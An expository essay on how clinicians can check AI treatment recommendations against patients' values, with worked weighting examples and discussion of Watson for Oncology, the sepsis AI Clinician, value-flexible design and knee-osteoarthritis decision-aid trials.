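# How well clinicians can check AI treatment recommendations against patient preferences, and which explanations help

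## What it takes to check a recommendation against a patient's preferences

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about an individual patient. The simplest kind, such as an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test, is decades old. Newer systems learn from hospital records and propose a drug dose. A clinician can also describe a case to a large language model, a program that learns to write from large amounts of text, and get a recommended treatment with reasons. Most medical AI still leaves the final decision to a human, as Zhang and Zhang (2023) observe in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*.

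A clinician reviewing an AI treatment recommendation has to judge whether the treatment is medically sound and whether it fits what the patient values. The second judgment is the preference check. It is a separate task from catching medical errors, because a recommendation can rest on correct facts and still be wrong for the patient.

### Decisions that turn on the patient

A preference-sensitive decision is a choice between medically reasonable options where the best one depends on how the patient weighs the outcomes. Treatment for low-risk prostate cancer, which usually grows slowly, is a standard example. Surgery removes the tumor but can leave a man incontinent or impotent. Monitoring means regular tests, with treatment only if the cancer progresses. It avoids those effects, perhaps permanently, but he has to live with a cancer that might spread. Different options can therefore be best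 for two men with identical scans. For bacterial meningitis, by contrast, antibiotics are so much better than the alternatives that hardly any patient's priorities would change the choice.

Writing in the Los Angeles Times in July 2026, physicians James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel include the prostate decision among many of this kind, along with procedures for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and operations for chronic knee or back pain. They say such decisions account for roughly a quarter of US health spending, but give no source for the figure.

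It helps to distinguish a patient's values from their preferences, though writers on the subject often use the terms interchangeably. Values are what matters to the patient, such as long life, independence, or little pain. Preferences are the rankings of outcomes or treatments that follow from those values. A man who values his independence has no preference between surgery and monitoring until he learns how each is likely to affect it. Importance weights connect values to preferences by giving a number to how much each outcome matters relative to the others in a decision.

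Clinicians usually check a recommendation against a patient's preferences through shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together based on medical evidence and the patient's values. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* (Macri and Roberts, 2023) describes the steps of this conversation. The clinician makes sure that the patient understands the illness, and the patient considers what matters most and why. The clinician then explains the options with their risks and benefits. They discuss how well each option fits what the patient has said, and the clinician helps the patient make the choice most consistent with those priorities.

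Macri and Roberts wrote a guide for holding this conversation when AI is involved, but they had not yet tried it in practice. Most of the values it lists (privacy, trust, accountability, compassion) concern the use of AI itself. A patient can be content with how a hospital uses AI and still be recommended a treatment that would mean giving up something he cares about. To check a recommendation against the patient's preferences, the clinician also needs his view of survival, side effects and burden.

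### A worked example

Suppose a system scores two treatments for low-risk prostate cancer from 0 to 1 on two outcomes: cancer control, and function (continence and sexual function taken together). The scores are fictitious. Surgery gets 0.95 on cancer control and 0.40 on function. Monitoring gets 0.85 and 0.90. Let w be the importance weight on cancer control, which leaves 1 − w for function, and let the overall score of a treatment be the weighted sum:

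- Surgery: 0.95w + 0.40(1 − w) = 0.40 + 0.55w
- Monitoring: 0.85w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 − 0.05w

Surgery is the better option only if 0.60w > 0.50, which means w must be above about 0.83. This is the crossover weight, the importance weight at which the best option changes. Surgery gains 0.10 of cancer control but loses 0.50 of function, so a man should want it only if he values a point of cancer control more than five times as much as a point of function.

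| Weight on cancer control (w) | Surgery | Monitoring | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.87 | Monitoring |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Monitoring |
| 0.83 (crossover) | 0.86 | 0.86 | Tie |
| 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.855 | Surgery |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Surgery |

A system that uses w = 0.9 scores surgery at 0.895 and monitoring at 0.855, so it recommends surgery. For a patient whose own weight is 0.6, monitoring is the better choice, scoring 0.87 to surgery's 0.73. The system's recommendation is misaligned, meaning that it is medically defensible but fits the patient's values poorly. This can happen even if the patient accepts all four of the system's outcome scores and those scores are exactly right, so better forecasts would not fix it. Surgery leads by only 0.04 on the system's weights, but a patient who follows the recommendation loses 0.14 on his own.

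In the Los Angeles Times, Weinstein and Gurel describe a retired teacher who arrived frightened and sure that there was one correct path, after an AI symptom checker flagged a heart rhythm abnormality and favored an invasive procedure. The patient most wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication with monitoring suited those goals better and also had good evidence behind it. They write, "The AI wasn't wrong. It just didn't know what mattered." This is an anecdote, and one of the writers works at Microsoft, which develops AI systems, but it clearly shows the difference between a recommendation that is medically wrong and one that doesn't fit the patient's preferences.

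Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, trace the separation to the medical decision analysts of the 1950s, who distinguished the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is for someone. A decision analysis lists the possible decisions and their outcomes, estimates each outcome's probability, assigns it the patient's utility, and picks the decision with the highest expected utility. In the prostate example, the four scores take the place of the probabilities and w takes the place of the utilities. Yu and colleagues argue that a recommendation always contains both probabilities and utilities, and that developers of medical AI have mostly attended to the probabilities. They do not expect physicians to start running formal decision analyses.

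A weighted sum is a crude model of a person's preferences. Some men would refuse any treatment that carried a real risk of incontinence, however well it treated the cancer, and no single value of w describes them. Real choices also involve more than two outcomes. The same logic applies in these cases, but the arithmetic is harder.

### What the clinician needs to have in hand

The example shows what a preference check requires:

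1. The patient's weights, here how much cancer control counts against function for this man.
2. The expected outcomes of each option, including the ones the system did not recommend.
3. The weights implicit in the recommendation.
4. A comparison, which establishes whether the crossover weight lies between the patient's weight and the system's.

The comparison is easy to get wrong because a system and a patient can weigh the trade-off differently and still favor the same option. For example, monitoring is the better option both at the system's weight of w = 0.7 and at the patient's weight of w = 0.5. A difference in weights makes a recommendation misaligned only when the crossover, the weight at which the better option changes, lies between the two.

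For the same reason, the clinician rarely needs the patient's weight to two decimal places. Anyone between 0.5 and 0.7 should prefer monitoring, and a short conversation might place a man in that range. Near the crossover, a modest error in the outcome estimates can matter as much as a misunderstanding of the patient's values. If function after surgery were 0.60 instead of 0.40, the crossover weight would drop to 0.75, and a man with a weight of 0.8 would do better with surgery.

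Yu and colleagues review several methods that decision analysts use to elicit utilities. A patient can rate a health state on a scale. In the time trade-off, she states how many years of good health she would accept in place of a longer period in a worse state. In the standard gamble, she chooses between living in the worse state for certain and a gamble with probability p of normal health and 1 − p of death. The questioner varies p until she has no preference between the two. If this happens at p = 0.8, the state has a utility of 0.8 for her, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1. These methods take time, and the answers can shift with the wording of the question, so researchers commonly survey a sample of the population and use the average utilities, which may not match an individual patient's. *Transforming clinical reasoning* (2026) argues that, in AI-supported decisions,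 a choice that is best for a population should not override the individual's values and priorities.

With only two treatments and two outcomes, a clinician who knows the patient's weights and has sound outcome estimates can realistically work out the best treatment without knowing the system's weights. But often the outcome estimates sit inside the system, and the clinician sees only "surgery recommended". The clinician then cannot tell whether to question the evidence or the trade-off, because a problem with either could lead to the same recommendation. A system using the patient's own weight of 0.6 would recommend surgery if it overrated function after surgery at 0.80 (the totals would be 0.89 for surgery and 0.87 for monitoring), a mistake that better data could correct. A system using w = 0.9 would also recommend surgery, even with accurate scores.

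### How weights get into a system unseen

Developers seldom choose w explicitly. Yu and colleagues argue that human values enter at every stage of building and using a model, and their first example is far simpler than AI: the equation that estimates kidney function. Its developers aimed for accuracy, meaning closeness to a more laborious direct measurement. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for whether a patient was Black, because the adjustment improved accuracy. Major hospitals began to challenge this in 2020, partly because the adjustment could delay a Black patient's eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance performance against equity. The dispute was largely over how much weight to give accuracy relative to the equation's other effects on patients.

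Value judgments enter a treatment recommendation system most directly through the outcome that developers train it to optimize. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, the "AI Clinician". Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, and doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward over time. They used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions, sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, and defined 25 possible actions by combining five dose levels of each treatment.

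The reward depended only on survival. The program received +100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes the same scheme. If p is the chance of survival, the expected reward is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, apart from a small discount for delay, so the program is trained to choose whatever raises p. A survivor who walks home and a survivor who never again lives independently both count as +100. This corresponds to w = 1 in the prostate example, the bottom row of the table, where the scores for function have no effect on the total. Under the policy the program learned, patients in the test hospitals would have been on vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in actual practice. Lasting but nonfatal harm from the drug would not have changed the reward.

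The team excluded patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, reasoning that decisions in those cases no longer aimed at survival and would have taught the program spurious actions. The stated reason for withdrawal was futility, so these patients had not necessarily asked to stop. The exclusion was sensible engineering, but it removed the cases in which the aim of care had changed, along with anything the program might have learned from them about when survival is no longer the goal.

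After critics pressed them on short-term goals such as blood pressure, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that treating to improve such numbers can worsen long-term survival. They based the system's reward on 90-day survival "as this is what matters to patients". That is a strong argument for choosing survival over blood pressure, but it assumes that survival is what patients care about most. The assumption probably holds for most people with sepsis and fails for some, such as a frail patient who dreads a long decline in an institution more than death. The same reply described the system as a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for clinical use, so the reward was not a policy imposed on patients.

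Other researchers later rebuilt the model as an interactive tool for clinicians, and the tool still recommends the action that most reduces mortality (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). Some designers have added intermediate rewards to make training more stable. The scheme in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) gives +15 for discharge and −15 for death, and adjusts the reward along the way for a score of organ failure and for lactate, a blood marker of cells short of oxygen. These adjustments track how sick the patient is, but not what the patient would accept in order to get better.

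Training on past practice also builds doctors' priorities into a system's recommendations. The AI Clinician could choose only among actions that doctors had taken reasonably often; in 513 of its 750 states, it suggested an action that more than 5 percent of the clinicians in the data had taken. This restriction is a safety measure, but it also means that a treatment few doctors offered is unlikely to be recommended, even if many patients would have wanted it. A system that imitates records would reproduce the trade-offs made by the doctors in them. IBM's Watson for Oncology learned from an even narrower source, hypothetical cases and the opinions of a few specialists. Yu and colleagues warn that when a society's values shift, or differ between groups, a model fitted to older data can give inappropriate recommendations even if the medicine has not changed.

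Language models also learn how to weigh outcomes from human feedback. After a model has learned to predict text, hired contractors write examples of good answers, and raters rank the model's outputs. A second model learns people's preferences from these rankings, and developers use it as the reward for further training. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, a predecessor of OpenAI's GPT-4. If raters tend to favor answers that recommend doing something over those that recommend waiting, the finished model will lean toward action, although nobody decided how much function a prostate patient should give up. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, one of Yu's co-authors, considers this a deeper ethical turning point than biased data, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). The result is a default value orientation, meaning the trade-offs a system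 makes when it is told nothing about the patient's values. Researchers have begun to measure these orientations in current models.

The last route is the prompt, the instructions a user or software company gives the model. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile. His growth hormone peaks at 8 nanograms per milliliter in a stimulation test, below the usual reference value of 10 but above the cutoff of 7 common outside the United States. He has no known cause of short stature, and his bone age is 15. Whether to give him growth hormone depends partly on where experts put the threshold for a deficiency, and at least as much on who is weighing the benefit. A doctor might weigh two years of daily injections and rare side effects against little or no extra height. The boy might think even a chance of gaining two centimeters is worth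 the treatment, and an insurer might disagree.

The team gave this case to GPT-4 in three separate sessions. As a pediatric endocrinologist, the model wrote to the insurer strongly recommending treatment. As the insurer's representative, it refused to pay, and as the boy's parents, it gently talked him out of treatment. It interpreted the same facts differently depending on its role. In the doctor's letter, it treated the bone age of 15 as a sign that little time was left for treatment. In the insurer's letter, it cited the same bone age as evidence that the boy was growing normally.

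The demonstration shows that GPT-4 could build a medically literate argument for whichever side the prompt favored. In the published version, the doctor's prompt was to write a letter seeking approval and the parents' prompt was to write a letter discouraging treatment, so both prompts specified the conclusion. Only the insurer's prompt left the answer open. Retellings make the demonstration sound broader. Harvard Magazine, for example, describes the model as assessing the case from each perspective and reaching opposite judgments.

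A model's responsiveness to its prompt can help or harm the patient. Weinstein and Gurel hold that AI has no information about a patient's goals, which is fair for a default answer. But a prompt can state those goals, and Yu and colleagues consider it desirable to be able to steer a model for that reason. They also expect companies to customize language models and embed them in larger products, where instructions may already be in place before a doctor types anything. The clinician may then be checking a recommendation whose prompt somebody else wrote.

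## The view that the patient's values must go into the system first

One way to address hidden trade-offs is to ask patients what matters to them before the system recommends anything, then rank the treatments by their answers. Rosalind McDougall, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne, argued for this in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Her example was Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments.

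### What Watson for Oncology showed doctors

Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, quote McDougall's description of the Watson program. Watson took the patient's age, sex, family history, test results, other illnesses, and type and stage of cancer from the medical record. The doctor confirmed these details and added anything relevant that was missing. Watson then listed treatments in three colors: green for recommended, amber for worth considering, and red for not recommended. It ranked them using statistics for disease-free survival, the time a patient lives after treatment without signs of the cancer. For each treatment, the doctor could open one tab of supporting studies picked by specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and another of studies Watson had found. Watson also provided information on side effects such as vomiting and anemia.

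A doctor using Watson therefore had part of what a preference check requires, since it showed several options and some of their outcomes, but not the weights given to those outcomes. The inputs McDougall lists are all clinical, and she says the program didn't disclose the value behind its ranking. Two women with identical records would get the same treatment marked green, even if one would accept any side effect to live longer and the other mainly wanted to keep working.

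The ranking was also less of a calculation than the survival statistics suggest. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* presents the findings of a 2017 investigation by STAT, a health news site. A couple dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering told Watson how to treat patients with given characteristics, so its recommendations followed their treatment preferences rather than the outcomes of earlier patients.

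The reporters sat in on a training session for bladder cancer, where three oncologists and five IBM engineers had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, which the surgeon in the room said seldom cures such patients. For many of the scenarios that day, the doctors had little evidence or the answer depended on what the patient would prefer, but they still had to assign colors without a patient there to ask.

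### McDougall's argument

McDougall starts from the premise of shared decision-making, that the best treatment depends on the patient's values as well as the clinical facts. She describes Watson as ranking treatments by a single value, living as long as possible. The ranking relies on a presumption that people hold this value, rather than on the patient's own choice.

McDougall sees two problems with ranking treatments by a default value. The ranking may not fit the patient, because people choosing a cancer treatment do not always want only to gain time. Doctor and patient may also miss that the ranking contains a value judgment, and so take the top option as the correct answer. Medicine has moved away from "doctor knows best" paternalism, in which the physician decides what is good for the patient. She warns that fixed and covert values in AI could bring it back as "computer knows best".

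The second problem matters more for the preference check. Clinicians can correct for a ranking that reflects someone else's trade-off, but they have no reason to try if they think the ranking is purely factual.

STAT's findings suggest that her description of Watson as ranking treatments by lifespan is too simple. If the colors came from specialists' treatment preferences, the program was not straightforwardly maximizing anything. Disease-free survival also differs from length of life, since a treatment can delay a cancer's return without making the patient live longer. But the findings strengthen the complaint about hidden values, because a doctor in another hospital could not have worked out which trade-offs the New York specialists had made.

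Watson contained another hidden judgment about which studies to believe. For *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) interviewed doctors involved in a Danish pilot of the program, one of whom complained that it relied on American studies that European doctors "completely discard". Asking patients for their values would not settle this dispute, which is over how well the treatments work.

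McDougall anticipates the objection that the patient's values can come in after the ranking. Doctor and patient could go through Watson's list together, compare the treatments' outcomes, side effects and duration, and choose the one that suits the patient. IBM advertised the product in much this way. She replies that this is fundamentally different from shared decision-making, because respect for autonomy means that the patient's values should determine how the options are ranked, and here the patient only reacts to a ranking somebody else has set. She thinks it is worse still if the system recommends just one treatment. She grants that doctors often fall short of the ideal of shared decision-making even without AI.

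The arithmetic only partly supports her view. In the prostate example, a man whose weight on cancer control is 0.6 should choose monitoring whether he applies that weight before or after seeing the system's ranking, as long as he sees all four outcome scores. The order matters when the list is long or incomplete. Suppose a system ranks ten treatments by survival and the doctor has time to discuss three. The treatment ranked seventh may be the best one for a patient who wants to stay out of the hospital, but they will never discuss it. If the patient's values go in first, that treatment can reach the top of the list without the doctor having to notice it was missing. This is probably the best practical argument for putting the patient's values in first.

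Ezio Di Nucci had publicly disputed McDougall's argument, but he and his colleagues add that once IBM builds disease-free survival into its product as the goal of treatment, that goal becomes the default wherever the product is used. Doctors have long debated whether it should be the goal, especially near the end of life. Developers also have a reason to choose outcomes that are easy to quantify, and many things that matter to patients are hard to quantify.

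### Value-flexible systems

McDougall proposes that medical AI should be "value-flexible", meaning that it responds to each patient's values and treatment goals. She contrasts this with value-sensitive design, an established approach in which developers study whom a technology will affect and build it around the values at stake. That approach mostly concerns values people share, such as privacy, so it helps less when two patients want opposite things from the same treatment.

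As a precedent, she cites a simulation project whose developers decided not to favor or exclude any stakeholder's values in advance. Each user could state which values mattered most and evaluate the options accordingly. A medical version would do the same for patients, and she thinks it could also prompt doctors to discuss values with patients, which they might otherwise not do. She leaves open how such a system would work in a clinic.

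### Value-congruence as a test

The studies of Watson did not test McDougall's concern. Most of them measured concordance, the share of cases in which the program's advice agreed with that of local doctors. Di Nucci and colleagues report that in an Indian study partly funded by IBM, concordance was 96.4 percent for lung cancer and 81.0 percent for colon cancer. The scoring was generous, because the doctors' choice counted as a match if Watson had colored it green or amber. When Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried the program on 31 virtual patients, only about 30 percent of the recommendations matched local best practice and about as many were completely different, according to Tupasela and Di Nucci.

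Neither result shows whether the recommended treatments matched patients' preferences. A program and a panel of oncologists can agree on a treatment that the patient would refuse if someone explained the alternative.

Rigshospitalet decided against adopting Watson. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it by 2017, according to Scientific American, but only two American hospitals had adopted it. In 2018, several news outlets reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" advice. IBM then retreated from the business, discontinuing a sister product, Watson for Genomics, in 2020 (Advisory Board, 2021). In July 2022, the investment firm Francisco Partners completed its purchase of data and analytics assets from IBM's Watson Health division and named the new company Merative (Imaging Technology News, 2022). The doctors' complaints had mainly been about accuracy and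 local fit, so Watson's decline is not evidence for or against value-flexible design.

In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes suggest a more relevant test, based on the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy. Pugh separates a decisional side (roughly, choosing in light of one's own values and beliefs) from a practical side (being able to act on the choice). Debrabander and Mertes argue that how Watson presents its results might affect the decisional side, and how it produces its knowledge might affect the practical side. On this account, a ranked list and an unranked table could affect a patient's autonomy differently even if both contain the same facts.

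Debrabander and Mertes borrow a measure called value-congruence from research on patient decision aids, which are tools that set out options and outcomes and help patients work out what matters most to them. Value-congruence is the degree to which the chosen treatment matches the values the patient reported. Researchers could ask patients about their values, let some of them decide with Watson and others without it, and compare how many in each group end up with a treatment that fits. Such a trial could at least partly settle the philosophical dispute.

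A high value-congruence score does not by itself show that a system responds to individual patients. Suppose that 80 of 100 men with low-risk prostate cancer have weights that favor monitoring. If all 100 get monitoring, value-congruence is 80 percent, although nobody considered any man's values. A value-flexible system would have to score above 80 percent to show that it responds to individuals. The score also depends on when researchers ask about values. If they ask only after the recommendation, a system that persuaded patients to adopt its priorities would score very well. If they ask only beforehand, a patient who changes his mind for good reasons during the consultation will count as a failure.

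### Turning a patient's weights into a ranking

A value-flexible system needs the patient's weights before it ranks treatment options. Collecting these weights does not require AI. Stacey, Hawker and colleagues (2014), in *Decision aid for patients considering total knee arthroplasty with preference report*, ran a pilot trial in which patients referred for a possible knee replacement used a decision aid and the surgeon got a report of their preferences. In a value-flexible system, those preferences would also go to the software, which would use them to rank the options.

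Statisticians have worked on the ranking step by studying individualized treatment rules, which select a treatment based on a patient's characteristics. The usual method looks for the rule that gives the best average result on a single outcome, such as survival, so it builds in the same trade-off for everybody. Bakoyannis (2023), in *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes*, uses multistate data, which track patients from one state of health to another, for example from a shrinking tumor to a growing one and then to death. Because these data show how long each patient spent in each state, the method can accommodate preferences about quantity versus quality of life.

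A small invented example shows how. Let a month in good health count as 1, a month of serious illness as v, and death as 0. Treatment A gives a patient 10 good months and 14 ill ones, and treatment B gives 16 good months and 2 ill ones. Their values are:

- Treatment A: 10 + 14v
- Treatment B: 16 + 2v

Suppose treatment A gives a patient 10 good months and 14 ill ones, treatment B gives 16 good months and 2 ill ones, and the patient values an ill month at a fraction v of a good one. A then scores 10 + 14v and B scores 16 + 2v, so A is better only if v is above 0.5. A patient who values an ill month at a fifth of a good one should choose B, which scores 16.4 to A's 12.8. At v = 0.8, A scores higher, by 21.2 to 17.6. Ranking by survival alone sets v = 1 for everyone, which favors A by 24 months to 18.

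In practice nobody knows in advance how many good and ill months a given patient will have, so the rule has to come from data. Bakoyannis uses a technique called outcome-weighted learning on the results of randomized trials. In its basic form, the technique gives each past patient a total value U, which in the example would be the good months plus v times the ill months. It then searches for the rule d that maximizes the average of

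U × 1{A = d(X)} / P(A)

where X stands for the patient's characteristics, A is the treatment the patient actually received, and P(A) is the probability of receiving it in the trial. The middle term is 1 if the rule agrees with the treatment received and 0 if it doesn't. Patients who did well therefore pull the rule toward giving similar patients the same treatment. A different v changes every U, and the rule may change with it. Randomization matters here because otherwise a treatment could look good merely because doctors had reserved it for healthier patients. Bakoyannis reports that the method performed well in simulations, even with small samples.

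This method still needs someone to supply v. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* tries to avoid asking by estimating patients' utilities from their clinicians' decisions. It treats those decisions as a noisy surrogate for what patients prefer, on the assumption that clinicians try to do what is best by each patient's own values. This is convenient because hospitals have plenty of records of decisions and few records of values. But if oncologists tend to overestimate how much their patients care about survival, the method will count that error as part of the patients' preferences, and McDougall's objection to Watson would apply again.

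### Trials of a decision aid that asks first

Two trials of Joint Insights come closest to testing this view clinically. Joint Insights is an AI-enabled decision aid for people with advanced knee osteoarthritis who are considering knee replacement. The right choice depends on the patient's preferences, since exercise, weight loss, painkillers and injections are reasonable alternatives to surgery for many patients.

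The aid has three parts. The first explains the condition and the treatments. In the second, patients rate how much lasting pain relief they want, how ready they are to take time off for recovery, and how much surgical risk they would accept. The third uses a machine learning model to estimate each patient's chances of benefit and of complications from surgery. Before they talk, the patient and surgeon both see a report that gives the predictions and summarizes the patient's preferences.

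Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, randomized 145 patients at a clinic in Texas and analyzed 129 of them. The control group got only the educational part and usual care. Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, ran a second trial with 201 patients in the analysis. The main results were:

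| | 2021: decision aid | 2021: education only | 2025: decision aid | 2025: education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 69 | 60 | 101 | 100 |
| Decision process score (0–100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Treatment concordance | 84% | 73% | 91% | 76% |
| Knee health at last follow-up (0–100) | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |

The decision process score, the primary outcome in both trials, improved clearly in both. It measures the quality of the decision-making process, so a patient could score high and still get a treatment that fits their values poorly. Treatment concordance comes closer to measuring value-congruence. The difference in concordance was not statistically significant in the 2021 trial (P = 0.19), but it was larger and significant in the 2025 trial (P = 0.0043). The published percentages for the 2021 trial, 76 and 64, are shares of everyone randomized, while the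 table gives shares of the patients analyzed.

The 2025 result is encouraging, but these trials measured concordance with a single questionnaire item. A full measure of value-congruence would cover several goals and determine which treatment they favor. Patients and surgeons also knew who had the full aid, which can influence questionnaire answers. The gap in knee health in the second trial, more than 22 points, is surprisingly large for an information tool, given that the two groups had similar rates of surgery. Jayakumar and colleagues cite a recent systematic review that found few high-quality trials of decision aids for knee osteoarthritis and inconsistent evidence that the aids work.

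More basically, these trials did not test McDougall's proposal, because the model did not use the patient's preferences as inputs. It made its predictions from data such as age, weight, smoking, X-ray grade, other illnesses and current knee function, and the report showed the patient's preferences beside the predictions. Joint Insights asks about preferences first, but it leaves the surgeon and patient to combine the answers with the predictions. The control group received neither the preference questions nor the predictions, so the trials cannot separate their effects. They support asking about preferences before the consultation as part of a package that includes predictions. A system that reorders treatments by a patient's preference weights would need its own trial.

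### Patients who cannot say what they value

An unconscious patient, or one with advanced dementia, cannot answer questions about trade-offs. Relatives usually have to judge what the patient would have wanted, and they may not know. Some bioethicists have proposed using software to help predict the patient's preferences. An early version would base its prediction on what people of similar age, sex and background say they would want. A personalized patient preference predictor would instead adapt a language model to material from the patient's own life, such as past medical decisions, messages and other writing.

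The main objection to predicting a patient's choice from population data is that it does not respect her in the right way. Even if most people like her would refuse a ventilator, that is a fact about other people, and the prediction is not based on her own reasons. Personalized prediction partly answers this objection, because it uses what she wrote and chose, which may reflect the reasons she acted on. But predicting a decision is still different from making one, and emails about work and family may reveal little about how someone would weigh six months on a ventilator. Personalized prediction should be compared with a relative's guess, which has the same two weaknesses and which a prediction could at least inform.

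The case for predicting preferences is much weaker when patients can speak for themselves. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, argue that AI may suggest possible priorities or prompt questions but "must not replace a patient's current account when the patient can participate". They cite a scoping review of 67 studies on using AI to measure or predict patients' values. Many of the applications predicted patients' preferences, but few were designed to help patients reflect on them. Most were theoretical or at the proof-of-concept stage. Their own framework is a proposal drawn from 21 sources, and nobody has yet tested it with patients.

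### What the view has to assume

Putting values in first works only if the weights elicited from the patient are good enough to rank treatments. The weights rarely need to be exact, but if they shift with the wording of a question or the patient's mood, they could change which treatment comes first when two rank almost equally. The software would then present the result as the patient's own ranking, and the doctor might be less inclined to question it than a ranking presented as IBM's.

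The format of the questions can also prejudge the treatment. Each preference scale in Joint Insights runs from non-surgical to surgical management. This makes the answers easy for a surgeon to use, but it is based on the assumption that wanting more pain relief favors surgery, which depends on how much relief surgery would bring the particular patient. If the scale measured only how much pain relief matters to the patient, the outcome model could be used to estimate how much relief surgery would bring.

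To use the weights it receives, the system also needs estimates of every outcome they refer to. Adding a field for the patient's priorities would not make the AI Clinician for sepsis value-flexible, because its reward is based only on survival. To account for independence after intensive care, for example, its developers would have to collect data on it, redefine the reward and retrain the program.

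With an explicit formula like the one for treatments A and B, anyone can check that the weights have an effect by changing v and seeing whether the recommendation switches at 0.5. When a language model is given the patient's priorities in a prompt, there is no guarantee that they affect its recommendation, because no formula links the two.

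## The view that the clinician supplies the patient's values

The alternative is to leave the patient's values out of the software. On this view, the system gives evidence-based advice about what each treatment is likely to do, and the clinician and patient decide which one suits the patient.

The best argument for this view is that a clinician can learn things no form would capture. A patient may mention that his father hated life after the same operation. A man who rates sexual function as unimportant may change his mind once the clinician explains what surgery could do to it. If the software had already ranked the treatments using his first answer, somebody would have to notice the change and run it again.

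Keeping patients' values out of an AI system also makes it easier to test. Developers can compare a forecast of incontinence with what happened to later patients, but they can't check a ranking of treatments that way because it combines forecasts with a judgment about which outcomes matter. The patient can also ask a clinician to justify the choice and hold the clinician responsible for it.

All this assumes that the AI's advice gives the clinician enough information to apply the patient's weights, as the four outcome scores do in the prostate example.

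### Advice and decisions

Ezio Di Nucci distinguished advice from decisions in a 2019 reply to McDougall's argument that Watson's fixed ranking threatened patient autonomy. The first of his three objections was that she confuses AI with machine learning, which is only one way of building AI. This matters for how far her conclusions extend beyond Watson, but it does little to answer her complaint about Watson itself, because a program can rank treatments by a single value whether it learned the ranking from data or specialists entered it by hand.

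His second objection is that she overlooks how machine learning could use large amounts of data to personalize medicine. More data could make forecasts more personal. A system might find that men with a particular history rarely become incontinent after prostate surgery. That would help a man with that history choose, but the system would still have no information about how much he minds incontinence.

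In his third and most important objection, Di Nucci argues that McDougall fails to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. Watson ranked the options, but the oncologist and patient still had to choose. If so, a ranking by survival overrides the patient's values no more than a textbook chapter on survival does. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) replied that she had not predicted catastrophe, and that systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

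The distinction is sound as far as authority goes, since the doctor could always ignore Watson. But Di Nucci and colleagues later acknowledged that in practice it is a matter of degree. They point out that Watson supports the doctor's decision partly by producing its own answer to the same question. Its possible uses therefore range from giving that answer very little weight to letting it determine which treatment to recommend.

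Where a system falls on that continuum depends partly on what it shows. If it shows a table of outcomes for ten treatments, the clinician and patient weigh them. If it ranks the treatments, it has already done some of the weighing, but the clinician and patient can still see the alternatives. If it gives only a single recommendation, it has done all of the weighing, and the clinician can only accept the recommendation, reject it or start again. The recommendation is still advice in the sense that the clinician may refuse it, but the clinician has no chance to supply the patient's values before the treatments are weighed.

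A human specialist's advice can also come without an explanation, as when a urologist writes only "I recommend surgery." The referring doctor can then call and ask whether the urologist would also recommend it for a man who dreads incontinence. A clinician can ask a language model the same question, but the answer helps only if it reflects what drives the model's recommendation.

The reason for using the system also matters. Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish strategic delegation, where someone hands over a task because the other party does it better, from economic delegation, where someone hands it over to save time or money. They argue that only a strategic reason could justify handing over the decision itself, and give the example of a system that was significantly better at estimating patient outcomes. Even that reason seems too weak for preference-sensitive decisions, because better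 estimates do not make the system a better judge of how much a patient should care about each outcome, though they do justify relying on its forecasts. With economic delegation, a hospital that buys a system to save doctors' time may use that time to see more patients, leaving doctors less time to ask each patient what matters to them.

### What "basis" means in American regulation

US regulation gives the clinician's review a formal role. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision support software that meets four conditions:

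1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software must meet all of these conditions to be exempt from regulation as a device. If it fails one, it can still reach the market as a device under FDA oversight. The fourth condition comes closest to the view in this section, because it makes a clinician's ability to check the advice a reason to regulate the software less.

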